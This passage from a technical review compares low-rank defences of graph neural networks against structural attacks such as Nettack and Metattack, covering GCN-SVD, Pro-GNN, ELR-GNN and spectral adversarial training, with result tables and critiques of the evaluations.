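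The degree threshold discussed earlier gives a rough guide to r, but in practice researchers tune r. Entezari and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 50, and found that 10 worked best on all three of their graphs. They compared these values on the attacked target nodes, which a real defender could not do without knowing the targets. In the Pro-GNN paper, Jin and colleagues instead chose r from six values between 5 and 200, using the loss and accuracy on validation nodes, which are labelled nodes held back from training.

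Validation accuracy is probably a better guide to choosing r against global attacks than against targeted ones. Metattack lowers accuracy across the graph, including on the validation nodes, so a value of r that lets the attack through should give low validation accuracy. Nettack targets a single node, so validation accuracy mostly reflects how much of the graph's ordinary structure survives the truncation. This would favour a larger r than is safe for the target.

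### Density, negative entries and memory

$A$ is sparse, but $A'_r$ usually has almost no zeros, because entry $(i, j)$ of each $u_k v_k^\top$ is nonzero whenever entry $i$ of $u_k$ and entry $j$ of $v_k$ are both nonzero. In the two-clique graph with its bridge, 26 of the 64 entries of $A$ are nonzero, but all 64 entries of the rank-2 approximation are nonzero.

Some of the new entries are negative. In the same example, the first component gives two ordinary nodes in different cliques a weight of 0.35, and the second, which separates the cliques, subtracts 0.38, leaving −0.03. The truncation has dropped the later components that would bring the entry back to zero. A negative entry makes the GCN subtract a node's features instead of adding them, and if a row's total becomes negative, the normalisation would need the square root of a negative number. GreatX avoids both problems by setting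 every entry at or below 0.01 to zero. The resulting matrix no longer has rank r in general, and it can still have far more nonzero entries than the original graph.

Storing the rebuilt matrix in full takes a lot of memory. For PubMed, it has 389 million entries, which take up 1.6 GB at four bytes each, while A has only about 89,000 nonzero entries. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the whole procedure on PubMed in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*. GCN-SVD used 6,266 MB of memory, compared with 1,484 MB for a plain GCN. Decomposing the matrix and training for 200 rounds took 6.6 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the GCN, so memory is the bigger problem on a graph of this size.

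The memory needed to store the rebuilt matrix grows with the square of the number of nodes. For OGB-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, the matrix would take 115 GB. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) describes this graph as still small by industry standards.

The usual implementation stores the full rebuilt matrix, but the method doesn't require it. To average a table of features H, the GCN needs only the product $A'_r H$. This can be computed from right to left as $U_r(\Sigma_r(V_r^\top H))$, where $U_r$ and $V_r$ hold the leading singular vectors and $\Sigma_r$ the singular values. For PubMed with r = 50, this requires storing about 2 million numbers instead of 389 million. The row sums can be computed the same way, with a column of ones in place of H. A cutoff like GreatX's rules out this shortcut because it must be applied to every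 entry of the matrix.

### Results against Nettack

Entezari and colleagues tested the defence on CiteSeer, Cora-ML and PolBlogs. They labelled 20% of the nodes, used half of these for training and half for validation, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. In each split they attacked 40 nodes: the ten that an undefended GCN classified correctly by the widest margin, the ten by the narrowest, and 20 chosen at random. They used Nettack to change each target's own edges and features, then trained a new GCN on the attacked graph. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly, with r = 10 for GCN-SVD.

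| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GCN-SVD, clean | GCN-SVD, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteSeer | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Cora-ML | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| PolBlogs | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Two other tables in the same paper give 0.06 instead of 0.09 for the attacked GCN on PolBlogs, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The defence made an attack that had almost always succeeded fail on most targets, and it lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 3 to 6 percentage points.

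Entezari and colleagues report that the defence reduced Nettack's success rate on CiteSeer from 98% to 36%. That 36% includes targets that the defended model would have misclassified without the attack. The attack lowered the defended model's score by 16 points on CiteSeer, 17 on Cora-ML and 22 on PolBlogs, compared with its score on the unattacked graph.

Nettack altered both edges and features, and the defence truncated both matrices, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from truncating the graph rather than the features. Truncating the features is also a problem on PolBlogs, which has no node features. Jin and colleagues use the identity matrix instead, but its singular values all equal 1, so it has no leading components and any choice of ten to keep would be arbitrary.

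Ngo and colleagues criticise the method of choosing 40 targets that Nettack's inventors introduced and many later papers copied, because it ignores node degree. In their tests with one to five flips, attacks on undefended models succeeded on only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes. They conclude that such evaluations overstate how fragile the models are. The criticism applies less to Entezari and colleagues, whose budget grew with the target's degree. But their degree threshold implies that truncation will fail on the best-connected targets, and a sample with few such nodes is a weak test of that claim.

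Later experiments also found a benefit against Nettack. Zhang and Ma (2020), in *DefenseVGAE*, attacked 500 correctly classified nodes on PolBlogs, changing only edges. With one edge flipped per target, a GCN classified 89.6% of them correctly and GCN-SVD 96.4%. With five flips, the GCN fell to 59.4% and GCN-SVD to 79.6%. Jia and colleagues attacked nodes with more than ten neighbours and found that GCN-SVD raised accuracy from 57.8% to 74.7% on Cora and from 52.4% to 74.6% on CiteSeer.

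All of these experiments used transfer attacks, so the scores are only upper bounds on the defence's robustness.

### A tensor embedding with the same idea

If keeping few components is what protects the classifier, other low-rank methods should resist Nettack too. Entezari and colleagues tested this with t-PINE, a method that represents each node by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a classifier predicts the label. It stacks two n-by-n matrices into a three-dimensional table, or tensor. One layer is the adjacency matrix, and the other connects each node to the K nodes with the most similar features. The method then approximates the tensor by a sum of d simple terms:

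$$\mathcal{X} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{d} a_k \circ b_k \circ c_k,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ have one entry per node, $c_k$ has one entry per layer, and each term multiplies every combination of their entries. The embedding of node i consists of the i-th entries of the vectors $a_k$. Unlike GCN-SVD, t-PINE compresses the graph and the features jointly, and it never converts the result back into a graph.

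Entezari and colleagues used d = 32 and K = 30 for the results below. The last column gives the score when they also truncated the attacked matrices to rank 10 before computing the embedding.

| Graph | t-PINE, clean | t-PINE, attacked | Attacked, truncated first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Cora-ML | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| PolBlogs | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

On the two citation graphs, the attack had little effect on t-PINE. t-PINE was less accurate than a GCN on clean data but did better than GCN-SVD under attack. Smaller embeddings were more robust than larger ones, but even with d = 512, the attack changed the predicted class of fewer than 40% of the targets on CiteSeer.

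On PolBlogs, t-PINE lost nearly two thirds of its score. Entezari and colleagues suggest that this was because PolBlogs nodes have more neighbours, which gave the attacker a larger budget. The partial recovery to 0.52 after truncation fits this explanation, since it implies that some of the damage was in components that a 32-dimensional embedding kept and a rank-10 approximation removed. The missing node features are another possible cause. If an identity matrix replaces them, all nodes are equally dissimilar, so the second layer has no information to compensate for damage to the first.

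### Results against Metattack

Jin and colleagues tested GCN-SVD against Metattack on four graphs, using 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation. The attack changed edges but not features. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Graph | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | GCN | 83.5 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
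| Cora | GCN-SVD | 80.6 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 58.9 | 52.1 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 72.0 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 56.9 |
| CiteSeer | GCN-SVD | 70.7 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 | 57.2 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 95.7 | 73.1 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 51.3 | 49.2 |
| PolBlogs | GCN-SVD | 95.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 68.1 | 57.3 | 48.7 |
| PubMed | GCN | 87.2 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 75.5 |
| PubMed | GCN-SVD | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.7 |

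On Cora and CiteSeer, GCN-SVD was barely better than no defence, and at some budgets it was worse. On PolBlogs, it helped a great deal at a 5% budget, but at 25% it did no better than guessing at random between the two classes. On PubMed, it lost less than one point of accuracy over the whole range of budgets.

Jin and colleagues say GCN-SVD did poorly because it was designed for targeted attacks and cannot adapt to global ones. This does not explain its good results on PubMed. To save memory and time, they used a weaker, approximate version of Metattack on that graph, which could have made the defence look good.

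### What later replications found

The weak attack is unlikely to explain GCN-SVD's robustness on PubMed, because the defence also stayed accurate in two replications with a 25% budget. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Metattack cut a GCN's accuracy there from 86.0% to 56.5%, but GCN-SVD's only from 84.0% to 83.8%. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the GCN fell further, to 46.1%, while GCN-SVD still reached 82.8%.

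The replications also gave more favourable results for GCN-SVD on the small citation graphs. Using default settings, Fang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under attack from 45.7% to 64.5% on Cora and from 49.9% to 62.7% on CiteSeer. Jia and colleagues reported smaller gains on these graphs. Their experiments are useful mainly because they covered several attacks, all with a 25% budget except Nettack. The table gives the accuracy of GCN-SVD minus that of an undefended GCN, in percentage points. MINMAX is the retraining version of Xu and colleagues' topology attack.

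| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −5.5 | −2.9 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Random flips | +1.3 | −2.8 | +7.1 | −1.5 |
| DICE | −3.5 | −0.4 | +5.0 | −1.3 |
| MINMAX | −1.2 | −1.7 | −7.7 | +24.8 |
| Nettack | +16.9 | +22.2 | +2.8 | +13.4 |
| Metattack | +8.8 | +8.7 | +18.2 | +36.7 |

GCN-SVD helped against Nettack and Metattack on every graph. Against DICE and MINMAX, it did slightly worse than no defence on Cora and CiteSeer. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Under a projected-gradient attack, GCN-SVD was less accurate than a GCN by 5.1 points on Cora and 7.5 points on CiteSeer, but 6.6 points more accurate on PubMed. It was also less accurate on Cora and CiteSeer under DICE.

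These results fit poorly with the idea that a rise in rank makes an attack easy to remove. On Cora and CiteSeer, the topology attack raised the rank much more than Metattack did, yet truncation helped against Metattack and not against two attacks from the topology family. This may be because the defence depends on how an attack changes the few components that truncation keeps, which the rank does not measure.

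The 7.1-point gain against random flips on PolBlogs fits the earlier calculation that truncation removes most of an arbitrary flip. On the other three graphs, losing genuine structure roughly cancelled or outweighed this benefit.

### How much of the graph does the defended model use?

One possible explanation for the results on PubMed is that the defended model makes little use of the graph. If a node's row in $A'_r$ is almost empty, the self-link that the GCN adds dominates that row. For example, if the row sums to 0.1, the self-link has a weight of 0.91 after normalisation. The model then classifies the node almost entirely from its own features, which an attack on edges cannot change.

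Jin and colleagues ran the comparison needed to check this, though for another purpose. They trained a GCN with an empty adjacency matrix, which leaves only the self-links, so the attack does not affect its accuracy.

| Graph | Features only | GCN-SVD, clean | GCN-SVD, 25% Metattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 62.1 | 80.6 | 52.1 |
| CiteSeer | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.2 |
| PolBlogs | 51.8 | 95.3 | 48.7 |
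| PubMed | 84.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

On PubMed, the model without a graph was simpler and slightly more accurate than GCN-SVD even before any attack, so the truncated graph added nothing to accuracy. The flat results there are therefore poor evidence that the leading components preserve useful structure under attack. The comparison doesn't prove that GCN-SVD relies only on features, since two models can have similar accuracy for different reasons.

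The size of the graph probably contributes. The largest r that Jin and colleagues allowed was 200, which is 1% of PubMed's components but 8% of Cora's and 16% of PolBlogs'. With so few of PubMed's components kept, most rows of its rebuilt matrix are likely to be nearly empty.

On Cora, using the truncated clean graph raised accuracy from 62.1% without a graph to 80.6%. Under attack, GCN-SVD did worse than the model without a graph at budgets of 20% and above on Cora, and 15% and above on CiteSeer. The attack had evidently altered the information the classifier received from the leading components, as the two-block example suggested many coordinated flips could do.

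How much the attack gets through may depend on r. A larger r keeps more genuine structure and also more of the attack, so a defence that costs little on the clean graph should protect less. The three studies of Cora line up in this way, each with a 25% Metattack budget:

| Study | Accuracy lost on the clean graph | Accuracy gained under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | 2.9 | 4.5 |
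| Jia and colleagues | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Fang and colleagues | 9.4 | 18.8 |

This reading is only plausible, because it rests on three points and the studies also differed in other ways. Zhang and Ma found an even larger loss on clean data in 2020. GCN-SVD reached 64.2% on Cora, against 80.4% for a GCN, and 59.4% on CiteSeer, against 68.1%. They considered the loss too large and left GCN-SVD out of their attack experiments on both graphs.

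Unlike PubMed, PolBlogs has no node features, so the classifier relies entirely on the graph. Its two classes largely correspond to two communities, which a few components can describe. That would explain why truncation works so well there at small budgets. Zhang and Ma found that under Metattack with a 5% budget, GCN-SVD kept 93.5% accuracy while a GCN fell to 77.2%. Once an attack has damaged the components that separate the communities, the classifier has no features to use instead.

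The budget at which the protection disappears is uncertain. Jin and colleagues found none left at 25%, but Jia and colleagues still measured 81.3% accuracy for GCN-SVD at that budget, against 63.1% for an undefended GCN. Jia and colleagues' attack did less damage to the undefended model than Jin and colleagues' did, which may explain part of the gap. Jin and colleagues' ten runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

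Fang and colleagues looked at whether the defence protects some nodes less than others. Under Metattack, GCN-SVD classified nodes with at most five edges about as well as nodes in general on Cora (64.1% against 64.5%) and PubMed (84.0% against 83.8%), but less well on CiteSeer (60.2% against 62.7%). Most nodes in these graphs have few edges, so the two groups overlap heavily and the averages can hide a larger gap. In Fang and colleagues' plots of accuracy by degree for Cora and CiteSeer, accuracy was lowest for the nodes with the fewest neighbours.

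### Compared with filtering edges by features

When a graph has informative features, a simpler defence usually does better. GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes that have few features in common, without any decomposition. Under Metattack at 25%, it was more accurate than GCN-SVD on Cora in all three studies, by 8.8 points for Jin and colleagues, 7.8 for Fang and colleagues and 13.4 for Jia and colleagues. It was also more accurate on CiteSeer in all three. The two defences were within 1.5 points of each other on PubMed.

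The strongest case for truncation is on graphs without node features, where GCN-Jaccard can't run. PolBlogs is one such graph. Of the eight models that Jia and colleagues tested on it under Metattack, only their own method did better than GCN-SVD, with 82.7% accuracy against 81.3%, and no other defence exceeded 65.3%.

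## Can a clean low-rank graph be learned during training?

GCN-SVD computes its approximation of the graph before training, so the labels don't affect which edges it keeps. Pro-GNN, introduced by Jin and colleagues in 2020, instead estimates the clean graph together with the classifier's weights. It resisted Metattack far better than GCN-SVD did, but on Cora, most of its advantage at the largest attack budget came from the node features rather than from low rank.

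### What Pro-GNN optimises

Pro-GNN learns a symmetric matrix S, which has a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes, and trains a GCN on S in place of the attacked matrix A'. With θ for the GCN's weights, it minimises

$$\|A' - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{GNN}(\theta, S) + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X).$$

- The first term keeps S close to the observed graph, on the assumption that the attacker changed only a few edges.
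- $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Penalising it favours a sparse graph, in which most pairs have weight zero.
- $\|S\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It stands in for the rank, which changes only in whole steps and so has no useful gradient.
- $\mathcal{L}_{GNN}$ is the classification loss on the labelled nodes.
- The last term measures feature smoothness. $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of S, and the term equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\|x_i/\sqrt{d_i} - x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$, where $x_i$ holds the features of node i. It is large when S gives a high weight to an edge between nodes with very different features.

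Jin and colleagues chose the weights of the terms, α, β, γ and λ, by validation performance. Like GCN-Jaccard, the smoothness term uses feature similarity, because attackers tend to join nodes with dissimilar features. For graphs without features, such as PolBlogs, they remove this term by setting λ to zero and call the result Pro-GNN-fs.

Minimising over S and θ at once is difficult, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts with S equal to A' and random GCN weights, and then repeats these steps:

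1. Move S a small step, of size η, down the gradient of the distance, the classification loss and the smoothness term.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of S, subtract ηβ from every singular value, set any negative result to zero, and rebuild the matrix.
3. Move every entry of S towards zero by ηα, stopping at zero.
4. Average S with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
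5. Hold S fixed and update the GCN's weights for a few steps.

Steps 2 and 3 handle the nuclear norm and the sparsity penalty separately because neither has a gradient everywhere.

### Shrinking singular values instead of cutting them off

Step 2 is known as singular-value shrinkage. For a matrix Z with singular components $\sigma_k, u_k, v_k$ and a threshold t, it returns

$$\sum_k \max(\sigma_k - t,\, 0)\; u_k v_k^\top,$$

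which is the exact minimiser of $\frac{1}{2}\|S - Z\|_F^2 + t\|S\|_*$. The subtraction does not accumulate without limit, because the distance term pulls S back towards A' in every round. If these were the only two terms, the process would settle with every singular value of A' reduced by β/2, or at zero if it was smaller than that. Jin and colleagues varied β from 0 to 5 when they tested its effect, so the largest setting would subtract 2.5.

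Unlike truncation, shrinkage also lowers the leading singular values. The two-clique graph with its bridge shows how the results differ.

| | Original | Truncated to r = 2 | Shrunk by 1 | Shrunk by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest singular value | 3.30 | 3.30 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Second | 2.79 | 2.79 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| Third | 1.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| The other five | 1.00 (four), 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
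| Weight of an edge inside a clique | 1 | 0.74 or 0.76 | 0.47 or 0.60 | 0.25 or 0.27 |
| Weight of the bridge | 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

Shrinking the singular values by 1 removes the five weakest components but keeps part of the third, which describes the bridge. The bridge then weighs slightly more than the average edge inside a clique. Shrinking by 2 keeps the same two components as truncation, but the bridge has 65% of the average weight of a clique edge, compared with 47% after truncation. The bridge is heavier because subtracting the same amount from both values weakens the second component proportionally more, and the second component separates the cliques.

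Shrinkage is more stable than truncation. If an attack moves a component's singular value from just below the cutoff to just above it, truncation switches from discarding the component to keeping it at full strength, while the result of shrinkage changes only slightly. More generally, shrinking two matrices never increases the Frobenius distance between them, but truncating them can.

The sparsity penalty probably has little effect on existing edges. With only the distance and sparsity terms, an edge of weight 1 would settle at 1 − α/2, which is 0.968 at the largest α that Jin and colleagues tried in their parameter analysis (0.064). The penalty probably mainly removes the small weights that shrinkage spreads over pairs of nodes with no edge.

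### Results under Metattack

The table shows percent accuracy at each budget, averaged over ten runs. The data splits and attacked graphs are the ones Jin and colleagues used for GCN-SVD.

| Graph | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |
| Cora | Pro-GNN-fs | 83.4 | 82.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 56.5 |
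| CiteSeer | Pro-GNN | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| CiteSeer | Pro-GNN-fs | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| PolBlogs | Pro-GNN-fs | 93.2 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 63.2 |
| PubMed | Pro-GNN | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| PubMed | Pro-GNN-fs | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 86.7 |

Unlike GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN lost almost no accuracy on clean citation graphs. Its accuracy was within half a point of an undefended GCN's on Cora and PubMed, and more than a point higher on CiteSeer. Pro-GNN helped against Nettack as well as Metattack. With five Nettack flips per target on CiteSeer, it was 23 points more accurate than a GCN and 11 points more accurate than the other defences. None of these attacks was designed to counter Pro-GNN.

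Jin and colleagues also found that, on PubMed and PolBlogs, Pro-GNN gave Metattack's edges much smaller weights in the learned matrix than the original edges. The PolBlogs result is more informative because that dataset has no node features, so the difference in weights must have come from the low-rank and sparsity terms and the classification loss.

### How much does low rank contribute?

At a 25% budget on Cora, Pro-GNN reached 69.72% accuracy. Without the smoothness term it reached 56.54%, less than the 62.12% of a GCN that used only node features. The graph learned with the low-rank and sparsity terms, even with guidance from the labels, therefore gave lower accuracy than using no graph, though higher accuracy than the attacked graph.

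This happened only in that setting. At a 20% budget on Cora, Pro-GNN-fs was still more accurate than the features-only model. It stayed ahead on the other three graphs even at 25%, by 2.7 points on CiteSeer, 11.4 on PolBlogs and 2.6 on PubMed.

In the same paper's ablation, Jin and colleagues kept the distance term, switched on one of the other four terms at a time, and found that the nuclear norm helped most on Cora and CiteSeer. In a separate test on Cora at a 10% budget, a suitable β raised accuracy by more than 10% compared with β = 0. The nuclear norm may still be insufficient on its own under a heavy attack. Pro-GNN-fs includes the nuclear-norm-only version as a special case, so if Jin and colleagues tuned Pro-GNN-fs well, the nuclear norm alone should have done no better than about 56.5% on Cora at a 25% budget.

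Tuning may also explain part of the shortfall. A very large sparsity weight α empties S, which turns Pro-GNN-fs into the features-only model. With only the distance and sparsity terms, this happens once α reaches 2. A search over a wide enough range could therefore have reached about 62%, but 0.064 is far below 2.

Results are also mixed on whether the graph must be learned during training. Jin and colleagues tested a two-stage version that first cleans the graph without the classification loss and then trains a GCN on the result. On Cora at a 5% budget, it scored 73.7%, which was 8.6 points below the joint version and also below an undefended GCN. The joint version led by only 1.0 point at 15%, and the two-stage version led at 25%, with 70.6% against 69.7%. Joint training helped most when the attack was weak. This may be because cleaning without labels damages a mostly intact graph, while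 a heavily attacked graph has less genuine structure to lose.

### Reducing the cost

Every update of S in Pro-GNN requires a full singular value decomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and S is a dense n-by-n matrix. In *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023) timed 1,000 training rounds of three low-rank defences, including their own ELR-GNN, on one graphics card. The table gives the total time and the accuracy under Metattack with a 25% budget.

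| Graph | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | ELR-GNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 65 s, 49.7% | 18.6 h, 69.7% | 119 s, 76.7% |
| CiteSeer | 62 s, 64.8% | 12.2 h, 68.9% | 89 s, 73.2% |
| PolBlogs | 22 s, 52.0% | 2.1 h, 63.1% | 52 s, 76.7% |

Pro-GNN's running time shows close to cubic growth in the number of nodes. Cora has 2.03 times as many nodes as PolBlogs, so cubic growth would make the running time 8.4 times as long, and the measured ratio is 8.8. At that rate, 1,000 rounds on PubMed would take more than a year. Jin and colleagues reported results for PubMed, so they presumably used far fewer rounds or a faster decomposition there.

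Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) had already tried to reduce this computation in *Speedup Robust Graph Structure Learning with Low-Rank Information*. Their method, LRGNN, splits the adjacency matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, which is meant to contain the attacker's edges. It minimises the rank of the first part and suppresses the second. They report robustness comparable to the best methods of the time with much less computation, especially on large graphs. They also built a sparse version that needs less memory.

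ELR-GNN avoids repeated decompositions by learning the singular vectors directly. Its first module computes the d leading singular values and vectors of the attacked matrix once. With the values in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_d$ and the vectors in $U_d$, it forms

$$A_d = \Lambda\Lambda^\top, \qquad \Lambda = U_d\,\Sigma_d^{1/2}.$$

The second module holds $\Sigma_d$ fixed and adjusts $U_d$ during training, alternating with updates of the GCN. At each step it sets every entry of $A_d$ below a threshold to zero and normalises the result to give $\tilde{A}_d$, the matrix that the GCN uses. The loss for $U_d$ is

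$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda_{sim}\|A' - \tilde{A}_d\|_F^2 + \lambda_{Fr}\|\Lambda\|_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss.

The last term, which Alchihabi and colleagues describe as a way to keep the weights reasonable, is also a nuclear-norm penalty. Since $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, its singular values add up to its trace, which equals $\|\Lambda\|_F^2$. ELR-GNN therefore penalises the same quantity as Pro-GNN without decomposing the matrix, although its penalty applies to the matrix before the small entries are removed.

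However, the formula for $A_d$ wrongly assumes that the left and right singular vectors are always equal, so a component with a negative eigenvalue enters $A_d$ with the wrong sign. In the two-clique graph with d = 3, the bridge should get a weight of 1.10, but the formula gives −0.39, which the threshold then sets to zero. Removing the bridge would help if it were an attacker's edge and do harm if it were genuine. Training can partly compensate by changing $U_d$, but $\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ can never have a negative eigenvalue.

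Alchihabi and colleagues compared ELR-GNN with the published Pro-GNN scores under the same Metattack settings.

| Graph | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 80.7 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| CiteSeer | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| PolBlogs | 95.9 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 80.4 | 77.5 | 76.7 |

On Cora, ELR-GNN lost more than two points of accuracy on the clean graph and only four more as the attack budget rose to 25%. At that budget, it was 7 points more accurate than Pro-GNN on Cora and 13.5 points more accurate than Pro-GNN-fs on PolBlogs. Pro-GNN was still better on Cora at a 5% budget, and Pro-GNN-fs was better on PolBlogs at budgets from 10% to 20%. ELR-GNN uses node features only through the classifier and has no smoothness term, so its 76.7% accuracy on Cora shows that a low-rank graph can be much more useful than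 no graph, even where Pro-GNN-fs failed.

Truncation alone does not explain these results. GCN-SVD used the same d on each graph but was 27 points less accurate on Cora and 25 points less on PolBlogs. In an ablation on PolBlogs at a 25% budget, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 52.2% without the term that keeps the learned graph close to the observed one, to 67.1% without the penalty on Λ, and to 50.2% when training started from random vectors instead of the truncated SVD. Removing the threshold lowered accuracy by less than a point. At a 5% budget, every version except the one with a random start stayed within 1.3 points of the full method, so the refinements mattered mainly under heavy attack.

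Alchihabi and colleagues justify fixing $\Sigma_d$ by stating that attacks leave the large singular values unchanged, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They tested only graphs with fewer than 2,500 nodes. The method learns n × d numbers instead of n × n, but applying the threshold still requires computing the weight of every pair of nodes, so the method would need further changes to run on very large graphs.

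### Training against changes in the spectrum

Adversarial training makes a classifier's predictions depend less on harmful perturbations by training on them, rather than by repairing the graph. This is awkward on graphs because edges are either present or absent, and searching for the worst edge flips in every training step is slow. Singular values and vectors are continuous, so a defence can perturb them with ordinary gradients.

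*Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* does this with a low-rank decomposition of the GCN's own matrix, $\hat{A}_r = U \Lambda U^\top$, where Λ now holds the r largest eigenvalues and U their eigenvectors. In each training step, the method computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to U and changes U by

$$\delta_U = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

the direction that raises the loss fastest. It does the same for Λ. The training objective is the usual loss plus half the loss with the perturbed U and half the loss with the perturbed Λ. With ε = 0.1 and r = 30, the perturbation of U is about 2% of its length.

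To first order, changing U by δ changes the matrix by $\delta\Lambda U^\top + U\Lambda\delta^\top$. This includes changes within the leading space and mixed terms that tilt the leading vectors towards weak ones, but no changes entirely among the weak components. Truncation already removes most of the changes among the weak components, so the adversarial training addresses the part of an attack that a low-rank approximation does not remove.

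An ablation separates the two contributions. The experiments used evasion attacks on 1,000 target nodes, and the attack budget for each node equalled its degree. The edge flips were computed against an undefended GCN. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Model | Cora | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GCN | 86.6 | 86.0 | 71.2 | 85.6 |
| None | Truncation only | 78.3 | 77.4 | 67.9 | 79.8 |
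| None | With spectral training | 84.7 | 86.2 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Nettack | GCN | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Nettack | Truncation only | 66.5 | 67.8 | 65.1 | 77.0 |
| Nettack | With spectral training | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.1 | 82.0 |
| Projected gradient | GCN | 7.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Projected gradient | Truncation only | 56.1 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 69.6 |
| Projected gradient | With spectral training | 69.6 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 75.8 |

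Against Nettack, truncation provided nearly all of the protection, and spectral training added only 2 to 5 points. Spectral training added more against the projected-gradient attack, up to 13.5 points on Cora. It also recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to truncation on the clean graphs, which may be its most practical benefit. The projected-gradient attack was a transfer attack, although the paper calls it adaptive.

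Training on real edge flips generalised less well. A GCN trained on graphs from the projected-gradient attack reached 45.2% against that attack on Cora, but only 10.1% against Nettack.

AT-GSE, from Liu and colleagues, also trains on graphs with altered singular values, but its classifier makes predictions from the full matrix, without truncation. It relies on graph subspace energy, the sum of the singular values between two chosen positions $k_1$ and $k_2$, which grew under the attacks they examined. Pro-GNN tries to reverse that growth, whereas AT-GSE exaggerates it in the training graphs. Its objective is

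$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\tilde{A}}\; \mathcal{L}_{GNN}(\theta, \tilde{A}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{GSE}(\tilde{A}, \beta_1, \beta_2),$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ give the two positions as shares of n, and $\tilde{A}$ should differ from A by no more than the attacker's budget.

To generate a training graph, AT-GSE first moves the adjacency matrix a step in the direction that increases the classification loss. It then decomposes the result, keeps the first $k_1$ singular values, adds a constant α to those from $k_1 + 1$ to $k_2$, and drops the rest. The Hoffman–Wielandt inequality limits α to the square root of the number of changed entries divided by n.

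Dropping the remaining components can change the matrix far more than adding α does. In the two-clique graph with $k_1 = 2$ and $k_2 = 3$, a budget of one flip allows α = 0.5. Raising the third singular value by 0.5 changes the matrix by an energy of 0.25, while discarding the last five components changes it by 4.09, about twice the energy of the flip. The generated matrices also have fractional entries, so they are not graphs an attacker could produce.

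Liu and colleagues tested AT-GSE in an inductive setting, where the test nodes are absent during training. This matters because a model that has already seen the clean graph can appear robust by memorizing it. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the GPRGNN classifier with a 25% evasion budget. GPRGNN is a graph network that learns how much weight to give each round of averaging.

| Training | Cora, clean | Cora, LRBCD | Cora, PRBCD | CiteSeer, clean | CiteSeer, LRBCD | CiteSeer, PRBCD |
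| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 58.1 | 61.2 |
| On LRBCD attacks | 81.3 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| On PRBCD attacks | 81.0 | 67.7 | 63.1 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 60.9 |
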